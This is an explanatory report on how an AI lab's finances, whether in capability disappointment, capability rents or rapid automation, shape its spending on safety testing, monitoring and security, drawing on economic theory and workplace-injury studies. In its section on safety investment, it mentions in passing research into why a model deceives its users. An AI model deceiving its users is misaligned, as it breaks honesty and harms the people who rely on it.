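# How an AI Lab's Economic Conditions Shape Its Investment in Safety

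## What are the three economic regimes, and what counts as safety investment?

AI labs, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are companies that build large AI models and sell access to them. Building and running these models costs billions of dollars a year, much of it for compute (chips, data centres and electricity). Labs cover these costs with sales and investors' money. They use the same budget for work that makes the models less likely to cause harm, such as testing a model before release or watching for misuse afterwards. How much of this work a lab does may depend on how its business is doing.

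Suppose a lab plans to spend $10 billion next year. If a funding round fails, the board might cut that to $6 billion. If a new model sells well enough, the lab might be able to spend $20 billion. Budgets do change this much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The effect on safety work is not obvious in either case. A lab short of cash might cut safety work early because it brings in no sales, or it might first cut the giant training runs because they cost the most. A lab with cash to spare might hire safety researchers or spend it all on the next model.

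### The three regimes

In capability disappointment, models or revenue fall short of what investors paid for, so funding becomes scarce or expensive. In capability rents, a lab's revenue is well above its costs because few rivals can match its models. Economists call the resulting profits "rents". In rapid full automation, AI does most or all AI research, which speeds up progress. Five observable signs help tell these regimes apart.

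| | Capability disappointment | Capability rents | Rapid full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue against forecast | Below | At or above | A poor guide, since compute may go to research instead of customers |
| Profit margin | Thin or negative | Wide | Either, depending on how much compute the lab keeps for itself |
| Access to capital | Funding rounds shrink, fail or come on harsh terms | Easy and cheap | Easy while investors expect the lab to win |
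| Share of research done by AI | Any, but progress does not speed up | Any | Most or all |
| Value of being a month ahead | Small | Large: a month of sales at high prices | Very large: the lead itself can grow |

A lab's revenue is hard to interpret without its forecast. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about 20% less than the company had expected. Profit margin, similarly, has to be considered alongside growth. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter, but investors grew hesitant only once fast growth no longer excused such losses.

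The share of research done by AI is harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track it, but the result depends on the measure used. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), but AI-driven work used only about 12% of research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. A high share would not be enough by itself, because progress also has to speed up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR, an outside evaluator, found development at Anthropic running about twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted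 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

No lab publishes the value of being a month ahead. One rough sign is how much customers spend on a new model soon after its release. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 a 5.9% share of API spending (what developers pay to use models inside their own software), compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same point after its release. The comparison is loose, because early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and a weak product's sales are poor evidence of what a real lead would earn. Automation would also change how much progress a month's lead represents. If AI makes research twice as fast, a one-month lead equals two months of progress at the old speed, and if AI makes it ten times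 as fast, the same lead equals ten months.

These regimes are simplified cases that real labs resemble to varying degrees. A lab can be in two at once, as when a profitable lab bets on automation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes an adjusted operating margin of 11% at Anthropic and reads the company's core plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI build better AI. Rivals can also be in different regimes at the same time. In early December 2026, by Forlini's account, OpenAI was struggling to fill a $20 billion funding round while Anthropic's shares traded 45% above their offer price.

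An industry-wide slump would affect labs unevenly. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five scenarios, sorted by how fast AI progresses and how few actors control it. In "The Plateau", private funding for huge training facilities dries up. In one ending, start-ups fail while the biggest firms, with their customers locked in, survive. In the other, a last oversized training run succeeds and enthusiasm returns, so a lab can also leave a regime quickly.

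### What a lab gives up for safety

Safety investment is any money, compute, staff time, speed or revenue that a lab gives up to make its models less likely to cause harm. It includes the time of research staff, since ten people who study why a model deceives its users could have built a product instead. It also includes the compute used for safety work. OpenAI's new safety monitoring added about 20% in compute overhead, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Security counts too, because measures such as tight controls on who can copy a model's files guard against theft but slow the lab's own researchers down.

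Other forms of safety investment take time or reduce sales. A lab can hold back a finished model for six weeks while outside experts try to make it help with a cyberattack. It can delay development, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it paused some frontier training. It can also restrict a release. In June 2026, according to R&D World, only members of a consortium called Project Glasswing could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Or it can leave out a capability, for instance by removing virology papers from the training data and selling a model that is less useful to biologists.

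The boundary between safety and capabilities work is debatable. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs publish how they use their compute, and they count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. Their strict rule makes it harder to relabel capabilities work as safety work, but it excludes some work that does reduce danger. This report defines safety investment by what a lab sacrifices for it, so work that a lab would do anyway to please its customers counts for little.

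Some of these investments are much easier than others to cut without outsiders noticing. Customers notice when a lab opens a restricted model to everyone, and journalists notice when an announced pause ends. But few outsiders notice when a lab shortens testing from six weeks to two, because the public sees only the release date. A lab can also move safety researchers to product work without dismissing anyone, and weak security may go unnoticed until a theft. Headcount is becoming a worse measure of safety investment as AI takes over some of the work. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research.

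Compute falls somewhere in between. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But the amount of compute is easier to verify than its purpose. Dean and Larsen list misclassifying capabilities work as one way a lab could cheat on their scheme, and they want labs to describe a random sample of projects and auditors to check the logs. They argue that, with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if a lab tries hard to deceive them. At many labs, an error of about 6% of total compute could still be as large as the entire safety research budget.

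Public records do not show how much AI labs invest in safety. Epoch AI divides spending at Anthropic and two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs, with no separate category for safety. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that labs publish little of their work on frontier language models, so a count of papers cannot show what fraction of that work is about safety.

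### Level, share and adequacy

"The lab spends more on safety" can refer to the level, share or adequacy of its investment. The level is the amount invested, measured in dollars, chips, people or weeks. The share is that amount as a fraction of the lab's resources. Adequacy is whether the amount is enough given the danger.

The share alone can mislead because it depends on the denominator. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of a lab's compute, other research takes 4%, and the classifiers that screen for misuse take another 4%. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. If the other research is all safety work, the lab could truthfully report that safety takes 4% of its total compute, 8% if it includes the classifiers, or 6% of its research compute. Anthropic's own estimate, about 6% for one week in July 2026, is a share of research compute.

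The three can move in different directions in a downturn. Suppose a lab cuts its budget from $10 billion to $6 billion, cancelling expensive training runs but keeping most of its safety staff. Its next model might be hardly stronger than the last, or the lab, desperate to impress investors, might find a cheaper training method and rush out a much stronger one.

| | Before the downturn | After, with a modest next model | After, with a rushed, stronger model |
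|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $10bn | $6bn | $6bn |
| Safety spending (level) | $600m | $480m | $480m |
| Safety spending as share of budget | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| Cost of the safety work the danger calls for | $1bn | $600m | $1.6bn |
| Part of that work the lab pays for (adequacy) | 60% | 80% | 30% |

In both versions the level of safety spending falls by a fifth and its share of the budget rises by a third, but adequacy improves in one and halves in the other. A boom can instead raise the level and lower the share. If the budget doubles to $20 billion and safety spending rises to $1 billion, the share falls to 5%. Adequacy again depends on what the lab builds with the other $19 billion.

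Nobody can fill in the fourth row of that table for a real lab, so economists model the danger directly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research (research to make models more powerful), safety research and customers. The model covers the takeoff period, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in nearly all cognitive work. It represents danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers this hazard. If the lab takes extra safety compute from customers, up to a fixed limit on their losses, and uses it early, a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed falls to 51%, and a 25% chance falls to 14%.

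The standard formula is P = 1 − e^(−H), where P is the probability of catastrophe and H is the hazard added up over the whole period. In Gan's high-danger case, H drops from about 1.39 to 0.71, and in the low-danger case from about 0.29 to 0.15. The same policy cuts the accumulated hazard nearly in half in both cases, but the remaining chance of catastrophe is about one in two in the high-danger case and one in seven in the low-danger case. A safety budget that looks generous in one world can therefore be far too small in another. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

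A fixed share may therefore become less adequate as models improve. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that safety's share of compute should rise with capability and reach 25% when models score 205 on an index kept by Epoch AI. The post assumes that danger doubles with every five points, which ptd calls heavily simplified. GPT-6 Astra scored 169, so under this assumption danger would double seven times, growing more than a hundredfold, by the time the 25% applies. The 25% figure comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of capital costs. That share suited a technology whose accidents were well understood, so it is weak evidence of how much would be enough for AI.

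### Finance terms and accident statistics

A firm faces a financing constraint when it can't raise enough outside money to pay for everything it considers worthwhile. Suppose a $10 million test would save a firm $30 million in expected lawsuits. If the firm doesn't have the $10 million and can't raise it, it will skip the test. A disappointing funding round does not prove that a firm is this constrained. OpenAI, for example, still had $130 billion on its balance sheet, a source told Forlini.

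Leverage is the extent to which a firm relies on debt or owes fixed payments. The more a firm owes each month regardless of sales, the less it can adjust when sales fall. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus on a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for compute through May 2029, or roughly $45 billion in total. But either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so the binding commitment is closer to $4 billion. Contract terms also matter for the larger totals, which range from the "$441 billion asterisk" in the headline of Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, to the roughly $800 billion of compute commitments that Mowshowitz counts.

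Under limited liability, a firm's owners can lose no more than they put in, however much harm the firm causes. If a lab worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, its owners lose $50 billion and other people bear the remaining $450 billion. Insurance may not cover the rest. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

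An externality is harm or benefit that falls on people outside the firm and does not enter its accounts. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes Anthropic for listing the ways AI could hurt its shareholders but omitting the harm its products could do to everyone else. The law can require a company to consider such effects. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1* (2026) states that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. The company decides how much weight to give each.

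Because labs reveal so little, much of the useful evidence comes from older industries, where researchers can compare firms' finances with their accident records. Suppose a study of 200 trucking companies finds that the least profitable quarter have twice as many crashes per mile. Lack of money may have led them to put off repairs. But crashes also cost money, so they may have caused the low profits. Bad management may have caused both, or the poorer firms may drive older trucks on worse roads. Struggling firms also have reasons not to report minor accidents, which would make the link look weaker than it is.

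Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by following the same firm over time, checking that money ran short before accidents rose, or looking for a financial shock unrelated to safety, such as a loss in an unrelated line of business. Even if they show that a shortage of money caused more accidents, that does not establish what the firm cut, or whether it cut anything on purpose.

A downturn's effect on rare disasters is even harder to detect. If a firm averages one serious accident every 20 years and a two-year downturn doubles its risk, it still has about an 80% chance of getting through those two years without one, compared with about 90% if the risk hadn't changed. A downturn without a serious accident is therefore poor evidence that safety held up. AI labs are harder still to assess because there are only a few of them, their histories are short, and the catastrophe that matters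 most has never happened.

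## Why would a company's finances change what it spends on safety?

In the simplest economic account of safety, a firm's finances make no difference. The firm compares the cost of a precaution with what it would save in accidents, wages and fines, and buys the precaution if the saving is larger. *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, by Golbe and Filer, starts from this account and from Modigliani and Miller's (1958) result that in a market without friction, a firm's value does not depend on how it raises money. In such a market, a $10 million test that prevents $12 million of expected losses would be worth buying even for a poor lab, because it could borrow the money.

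Real markets have friction. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990), a study of airlines, lists three families of theory about how that friction could affect safety, covering firms that can't raise money, firms close to bankruptcy, and firms that depend on their reputation. Research on banks and on managers' behaviour adds other theories. The theories often disagree about whether a shortage of money makes a firm more or less careful, and Rose considers them only suggestive until someone tests them.

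### Expensive outside money

Outside investors know less about a firm than its managers do. When a firm offers to sell new shares, investors may suspect that the managers think the shares are overpriced, so they offer less. Myers and Majluf (1984) argued that this makes a firm's own earnings its cheapest source of money. Golbe and Filer apply the argument to safety. Suppose each dollar raised from outside costs a lab $1.30. Funding the $10 million test that way would cost $13 million and save $12 million, so the lab will run the test only if it already has the cash.

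Tight finances can reduce any kind of spending, but safety may suffer more than most. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) points out that the benefits of safety spending arrive slowly and that serious accidents are rare, which makes the benefits hard to measure and the spending hard to justify to investors. A lab can show investors its sales or benchmark scores more easily than it can show that last year's security work prevented a theft.

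Debt could also make a firm safer. Cohn and Wardlaw cite Jensen's (1986) argument that regular debt payments discipline managers, because a firm that has to make them can't afford to be inefficient. If the same sloppiness causes both waste and accidents, a tight budget might reduce both. This seems more plausible for a factory with badly maintained machines than for a lab deciding whether to delay a release. A lab that skips a test to save six weeks is doing so deliberately, and more financial pressure would give it another reason to skip the test.

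### Losses that fall on someone else

A firm that owes a lot of money may prefer gambles that are bad on average. Jensen and Meckling (1976) compare this to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a small stake of your own. Suppose a firm owes $100 million and can choose between two plans. The safe plan will bring in $110 million. The gamble has a 20% chance of bringing in $300 million and an 80% chance of bringing in $20 million.

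| | Safe plan | Gamble (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | $110m | $76m |
| Lenders receive | $100m | $36m |
| Owners receive | $10m | $40m |

The gamble destroys $34 million of value on average, but the owners still prefer it because they keep all the money above $100 million and the lenders bear most of the losses. This is called risk-shifting, and cutting safety work can have the same structure. The owners keep the savings if nothing goes wrong, but the lenders share the loss if an accident bankrupts the firm. Debt can also discourage safety spending even when the owners don't want to gamble. Jensen and Meckling credit Myers with observing that an indebted firm may refuse a worthwhile investment because the benefit would go to its lenders.

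Jensen and Meckling argue that lenders can anticipate this and will charge more for the loan or write limits on risky behaviour into the contract, so the owners bear the cost of their own incentive to take risks. They add that lenders would find it almost impossible to write a contract covering every risky decision without running the firm themselves. AI labs also raise much of their money by selling shares, and shareholders have no fixed claim for managers to put at risk. For labs, the more important group is probably the people an accident would harm. Like lenders, they would bear losses if a risky decision went badly, but they never agreed to take that risk and can't charge for it.

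Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses this case. A person or firm is "judgment proof" if it can't pay for all the harm it causes. Harm beyond its assets gives it no extra reason to be careful. Shavell proves that if the law makes injurers pay for any harm they cause, those with very few assets take no care, and above some threshold care rises with assets. He also distinguishes whether a firm does something from how carefully it does it. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, and also spend too little on making it safe. A lab likewise decides both whether to train a dangerous model and how carefully to test it.

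Neither a negligence rule nor compulsory insurance reliably solves this problem. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays nothing if it took proper care, which gives it a stronger reason to meet the standard. But Shavell shows that a firm with few enough assets will ignore the standard anyway. Compulsory insurance would make the firm pay for the expected harm through its premiums, but if insurers can't see how careful the firm is, insurance can make it less careful because its own assets are no longer at risk. In Shavell's example, an insurer can't tell how well a utility trains its operators. Insurers would probably have similar trouble judging a lab's internal testing.

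If a downturn shrinks a lab's assets, limited liability should make the lab less careful. But firms near bankruptcy also have reasons to be cautious. Golbe and Filer note that only about 10% of firms in financial distress are liquidated, and that shareholders often keep something even after a formal bankruptcy. Bankruptcy is expensive, and managers may lose their jobs. A firm that could survive a bad year, but not an accident in the same year, might therefore spend more on preventing accidents. Golbe and Filer conclude that theory alone can't determine the net effect of debt on safety.

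### Profits worth protecting

A firm can lose both its current assets and the profits it expects to make in future. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, call the present value of the expected profits "franchise value". They imagine a bank, FirstRisk, that has almost nothing to lose and lends to a risky start-up. The start-up comes to lead its industry and becomes FirstRisk's best customer, so the bank can now expect years of steady profits from it. FirstRisk's owners stop making risky loans because they would lose those profits if the bank failed.

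In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) used the same idea to explain why American banks ran into trouble in the 1980s. Keeley hypothesized that growing competition had reduced the value of a banking licence, so banks took more risk. Demsetz and colleagues describe a more severe case at savings and loan associations, which mostly lent for mortgages. Rising interest rates wiped out much of their capital while their future profits were also shrinking. Many then used government-insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial property, and taxpayers eventually paid for the losses.

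Demsetz and colleagues studied data on more than 100 bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994 and found that those with more franchise value held more capital and safer assets. However, they measured franchise value partly from share prices, and investors may pay more for shares in a careful bank, so caution could be a cause of high franchise value as well as a result.

Large profits can also lead to large risks. The Swiss bank UBS earned a return of over 30% on capital in its wealth management business, but lost more than $50 billion in 2008 on a portfolio it had built in two years. The insurer AIG, one of only three American companies with the top credit rating, lost over $100 billion. *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2019) explains such cases with a model in which a bank has a stable core business and can also make side investments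 as large as its lenders will finance.

How much of a failed side investment's loss the owners bear depends on its size. Suppose the core business is worth $10 billion to its owners. They would bear all of a $5 billion loss on a side investment, but only $10 billion of a $50 billion loss, with lenders bearing the other $40 billion. The owners' gain from a successful investment keeps growing with its size, while their loss stops at $10 billion. A more profitable core business gives owners more to lose, but it also makes lenders willing to finance a larger side investment. If borrowing is easy enough, the second effect can outweigh the first.

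Martynova and colleagues chose the cases of UBS and AIG because they went wrong, so these cases illustrate the model but don't test it. The two firms may also simply not have understood the risk, though Martynova and colleagues reply that mortgage lenders knew about it and that prices at least partly reflected it. In an extension of the model, a bank runs its core business more carefully and takes more risk elsewhere, because a reliable core business helps it borrow. A lab could similarly test its chatbot thoroughly for business customers, then borrow against those sales to train a far more dangerous model.

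### A reputation that customers check late

Customers may leave an unsafe firm, but only once they find out it is unsafe. Until then, the firm can cut quality and charge the old price. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) works out how large a profit margin a firm needs before maintaining quality is more profitable than secretly cutting it.

Suppose a safe product costs $100 to make and a careless version costs $60. A firm that cheats saves $40 per unit for one year and then has to leave the market. A firm that stays honest earns its normal margin M every year, starting today, which is worth M(1 + r)/r at an interest rate of r. Cheating earns M + $40. Honesty is therefore at least as profitable if M is at least r × $40, or $4 per unit at an interest rate of 10%.

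That calculation assumes customers notice cheating after one year. If they take five years, Shapiro's formula gives a margin of about $24. If they have only a one in ten chance of discovering it each year, the margin must be $40. A highly profitable firm can meet these conditions more easily than one in a price war. A firm desperate for cash also puts more value on having money now, which works like a higher interest rate and raises the margin it needs. The same could happen in a race under rapid automation, if a month's delay becomes very damaging.

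Customers may never discover some dangers through ordinary use. Shapiro (1980), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality and Seller Reputation*, gives the example of a car's structural integrity, which a driver may never learn about without a crash. AI customers soon notice if a model invents facts or insults them, but they won't notice if a lab protects its model files badly or didn't check whether the model would help someone make a weapon. Reputation should therefore give even a very profitable lab more reason to invest in everyday reliability than in preventing rare catastrophes.

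*Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (Maksimovic and Titman, 1991) shows that debt can make a firm's promise of high quality less believable. Debt can have the opposite effect for firms whose assets would still sell for a high price in liquidation. A lab that owns chips it could resell may be closer to this second case than a lab whose main assets are its staff and its latest model.

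### Targets and spare resources

Managers often don't weigh costs and probabilities, though the theories so far assume that firms do. March and Shapira, in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), conclude that managers focus on critical performance targets and pay little attention to probability estimates. This fits Cyert and March's behavioural theory of the firm (1963), which holds that managers mostly leave things as they are when they are meeting their target, but search for changes and accept more risk when they miss it.

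The effect may reverse if failure would ruin the company. *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (1980) reports on choices by 224 managers from the US, Canada and Europe. When no possible loss was ruinous, 71% preferred the riskier option for returns below target. Then 75 of the managers considered choices that included ruinous losses, and 64% of them switched to avoiding risk. The choices were hypothetical, and in practice managers may not recognise a ruinous loss in advance.

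Spare money and staff affect how a firm reacts to missing a target. *Less Likely to Fail*, a study of shipbuilders, argues that ample resources protect managers from the fear of failure, so a rich firm that misses its target is more likely to take risks than a poor one. On this theory, OpenAI in late 2026, short of its revenue forecast but with plenty of cash, should take more risk. However, limited liability and expensive outside money would give a lab with that much cash little reason to do so.

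Spare resources can also help safety directly. A lab with idle chips and researchers who have no deadline can investigate an odd result that may turn out to be dangerous. Automation might remove this slack even at a rich lab. If AI systems can do useful research with any chip they get, no chip will be idle, and every hour of chip time spent on safety will be taken from capability research.

### A worked example

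A small model shows how several of these forces combine. It extends Shavell's, in which an injurer minimises the cost of care plus the expected cost of accidents. A firm chooses its safety spending s, in millions of dollars, to minimise

(1 + m + c)s + p·e^(−ks)·B

The first part is the cost of safety. Each dollar spent on safety costs the firm that dollar, plus m if money is scarce, plus c for the value of the lead it loses. If a $10 million test delays a release by a week and the week is worth $200 million, c is 20. The second part is the expected loss from an accident, where p is the probability of an accident if the firm spends nothing on safety, k is how quickly spending lowers that probability, and B is what the firm itself would lose, including its assets, future profits and reputation.

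The firm should keep spending until another million dollars costs as much as it saves. The cost of another million is 1 + m + c, and the saving is kpB·e^(−ks). Setting them equal gives

s* = (1/k)·ln(kpB/(1 + m + c))

If kpB is smaller than 1 + m + c, even the first dollar spent on safety is a bad investment for the firm, so it spends nothing.

Suppose p is 0.2 and k is 0.02 per $1 million, so that every $35 million spent halves the remaining risk. All the inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real lab.

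| Case | Firm's own loss (B) | Cost per safety dollar (1 + m + c) | Safety spending | Accident probability left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rents | $10bn | $1 | $184m | 0.5% |
| Capability disappointment | $2bn | $1.50 | $84m | 3.8% |
| Race under automation | $50bn | $21 | $113m | 2.1% |
| Capability rents, counting $1,000bn of harm to others | $1,010bn | $1 | $415m | 0.005% |

The disappointed lab spends less than half as much as the profitable one. About $80 million of the $101 million difference comes from its having less to lose, and only $20 million from its higher cost of capital. A rescue loan at normal interest rates would therefore close a fifth of the gap. The racing lab has five times as much to lose as the profitable lab but spends less, because the cost of delay outweighs the effect of having more to lose.

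The externality, the harm to others that the lab doesn't pay for, makes a bigger difference than any of the changes in regime. At $184 million of safety spending, the profitable lab leaves other people with a 0.5% chance of a $1,000 billion disaster, an expected loss of $5 billion. Another $231 million would reduce that loss to about $50 million, but the lab has no financial reason to spend it. A negligence rule might not help either. Suppose the law required $415 million of safety spending and made the lab liable if it spent less. The lab would still ignore the rule, because $184 million of safety spending plus its own expected loss of $50 million comes to only $234 million. Obeying would cost less only if the lab had roughly $370 billion to lose.

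The ranking of the cases depends only on B divided by (1 + m + c), since p and k are the same in every case. The disappointed lab's low figure is fairly secure if that lab has less to lose and pays more to raise money. The other comparisons depend heavily on c. If c were below 4 for the racing lab, it would spend more than the profitable lab, and if c were above 36.5, it would spend less than the disappointed one. Setting c to zero also favors the profitable lab, because a month's lead is worth a lot to a lab with high margins. If each safety dollar cost the profitable lab more than $6.50 in lost lead, it would spend less than the disappointed lab.

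These figures are dollar amounts, and the lab that spends more dollars on safety can still be spending a smaller share of its budget. With the budgets imagined earlier, a lab whose model sells well would spend 0.9% of its $20 billion on safety, and a lab whose funding round fails would spend 1.4% of its $6 billion.

Whether a lab spends enough on safety depends on how dangerous its models are, which the table holds constant. If p doubled, each lab would spend another $35 million and its accident probability would stay the same. The outcome would be worse if stronger models also made safety work less effective. If k were halved, the profitable lab would spend about $300 million instead of $184 million, and its accident probability would still double from 0.5% to 1%.

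The model also leaves out several of the channels. The firm can't choose a smaller or less dangerous project, so the model doesn't cover Shavell's nuclear plant or the oversized bets described by Martynova and colleagues. The model also has no managers who chase targets and no spare staff. Every dollar costs the firm the same to raise, whereas a real lab may hit a hard limit on how much it can raise. Rivals don't react to what the firm does, and this omission matters most in a race. The firm knows k, but a real lab can only guess how much risk its safety work removes.

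### What each channel predicts

The table below shows the predicted effect of each channel on safety spending, compared with spending at a lab that has ordinary profits and no urgent race. These predictions can then be checked against evidence from other industries and from the labs themselves.

| Channel | Capability disappointment | Capability rents | Rapid full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive outside money | Less | More | More, while investors keep paying |
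| Limited liability | Less, as assets shrink | More, but far below what the full harm would justify | More if the lab's value grows, but still far below the full harm |
| Future profits | Less | More, unless easy borrowing finances larger gambles | More, if the lab expects to stay ahead |
| Reputation | Less | More, for dangers that customers can see | Less, if delay is very costly |
| Managers' targets | Less if the gap looks repairable, more if failure looks fatal | Little change while the lab meets its targets | Less, if the target is to stay ahead |
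| Spare resources | Less | More, though they can also pay for gambles | Less, if AI researchers can use every chip |
| Value of the lead | Little change | Less | Much less |

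## Do firms short of money have more injuries at work?

Most of the theories above predict that a firm short of money will spend less on safety, but a few predict the opposite. Researchers can test these predictions with data on workplace injuries, because the US government collects injury counts from hundreds of thousands of workplaces every year. The results mostly support the first prediction. Firms with more debt, or with a sudden loss of cash, tend to injure more workers. The effects are modest, usually a 5 to 10% rise in injuries for a fairly large change in a firm's finances, and no single study proves what causes them.

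### Debt and injuries at the same workplace

Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records from the Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the company that owned each workplace. Their data cover 25,380 factories, shops, warehouses and offices belonging to 2,251 firms. Employers had to log every injury that needed more than first aid, and the average workplace logged about 4 a year for every 100 workers.

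As expected, injuries are more common at firms with high debt and less common at firms with plenty of cash. But firms with dangerous machinery may also borrow more, because machinery makes good collateral. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore used the 7,918 workplaces that appear in the data more than once to test whether injuries rose at the same workplace after its owner took on more debt. They also controlled for changes that affected a whole industry or state in a given year.

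Higher debt was still linked to more injuries. When a firm's debt rose by 22% of its assets, its injury rate was 5.6% higher the next year. At a plant with 1,000 workers, that means about 44 injuries instead of 41. The increase was 6.5% for injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, and 7.7% for all injuries in industries that rely heavily on physical equipment. These effects are small, but the 5.6% is larger than existing estimates of how much a safety inspection that ends in a fine reduces injuries. Debt in each of the previous two years predicted injuries, but debt in the following year did not, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the debt. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite Nie and Zhao (2015), who found more deaths at Chinese coal-mining firms with more debt.

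The link with cash disappeared once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. A shortage of cash could still cause injuries, because a firm that has just spent heavily on safety has less cash and fewer injuries, which would hide the harm done by a shortage. To avoid this problem, researchers need cases where a firm's cash rises or falls for reasons outside the firm's control.

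### Three sudden changes in cash

Cohn and Wardlaw found three such events. In each case, they matched workplaces whose owners gained or lost cash with similar workplaces whose owners didn't, and compared how injuries changed.

In 2004, Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, and they brought home $312 billion. Injuries then fell at the American workplaces of firms with foreign profits, compared with similar workplaces. When credit markets froze in late 2007, firms with a lot of debt coming due could not easily replace it, and injuries rose at their workplaces. The oil price rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, then fell to the $40s in 2009. When oil was expensive, oil companies could move their extra cash to their other businesses, and injuries at those businesses fell.

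| Event | Exposed workplaces | Estimated effect of a large change in cash | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | 949 | 8.7% fewer injuries after a gain | Firms may have moved dangerous work abroad |
| Credit freeze, 2007–08 | 575 | 11.9% more injuries after a loss | The comparison workplaces were too different |
| Oil price, 2002–09 | 150 | 8.4% fewer injuries after a gain | Only 19 firms |

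A "large change" is 14.6% of a firm's assets, one standard deviation of yearly cash flow. The tax holiday and the credit freeze each involved only about 4% of assets, and injuries at the exposed workplaces changed by 2 to 3%. Cohn and Wardlaw scaled these effects up to that size and advise caution about the results. The 11.9% figure looks too high, since their reported credit-freeze effect scales to only about 9% by the same method.

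The credit freeze is the weakest of the three tests. About 59% of the exposed workplaces were in consumer industries, compared with 21% of the comparison group, and injury trends in the two groups already differed before the crisis. When Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces on one characteristic at a time, injuries rose more at the exposed workplaces in all 12 versions, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. The oil result depends partly on which companies count as oil companies, and with a narrower definition the main estimate is no longer significant.

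Cohn and Wardlaw accept that each test's result could have other explanations. They argue that a hidden cause would have to produce the same effects as a shortage of money in three unrelated events, which seems unlikely.

In the tax holiday and the oil boom, injuries fell mainly at firms with a lot of debt. The estimates show no clear fall for a firm with no debt. A financing constraint would produce this pattern, because extra cash changes little at a firm that could already pay for what it wanted. By the same logic, a failed funding round should harm safety less at a lab with years of cash in hand.

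### Why an older study found the opposite about debt

Golbe and Filer used federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) records of 5,492 inspections between 1972 and 1987 at 793 plants in 13 American industries. They counted serious violations of safety rules instead of injuries.

In one working paper, more profitable firms had fewer violations. The estimates imply that firms with operating margins 5.5 percentage points higher than others in their industry had about 18% fewer serious violations. The relationship had the same direction in all nine industries that could be tested separately, though the evidence was weak in several.

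Firms with more debt also had fewer violations, especially if they were struggling. A debt ratio 22 percentage points higher was associated with about 14% fewer serious violations at firms that were losing money and about 10% fewer at firms with margins below 10%. There was no reliable effect at firms with higher margins. Golbe and Filer suggest that lenders may watch struggling firms closely, or that managers near bankruptcy may take extra care to avoid an accident.

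Both studies could be right, because violations and injuries are different. A firm can cut training or speed up work without breaking a rule that an inspector would notice. Lenders also prefer equipment they can inspect and resell, so an indebted firm may buy machinery that meets the rules while neglecting precautions that nobody can see. Golbe and Filer acknowledge that a firm with fewer violations may have changed the kind of safety it buys without buying more of it.

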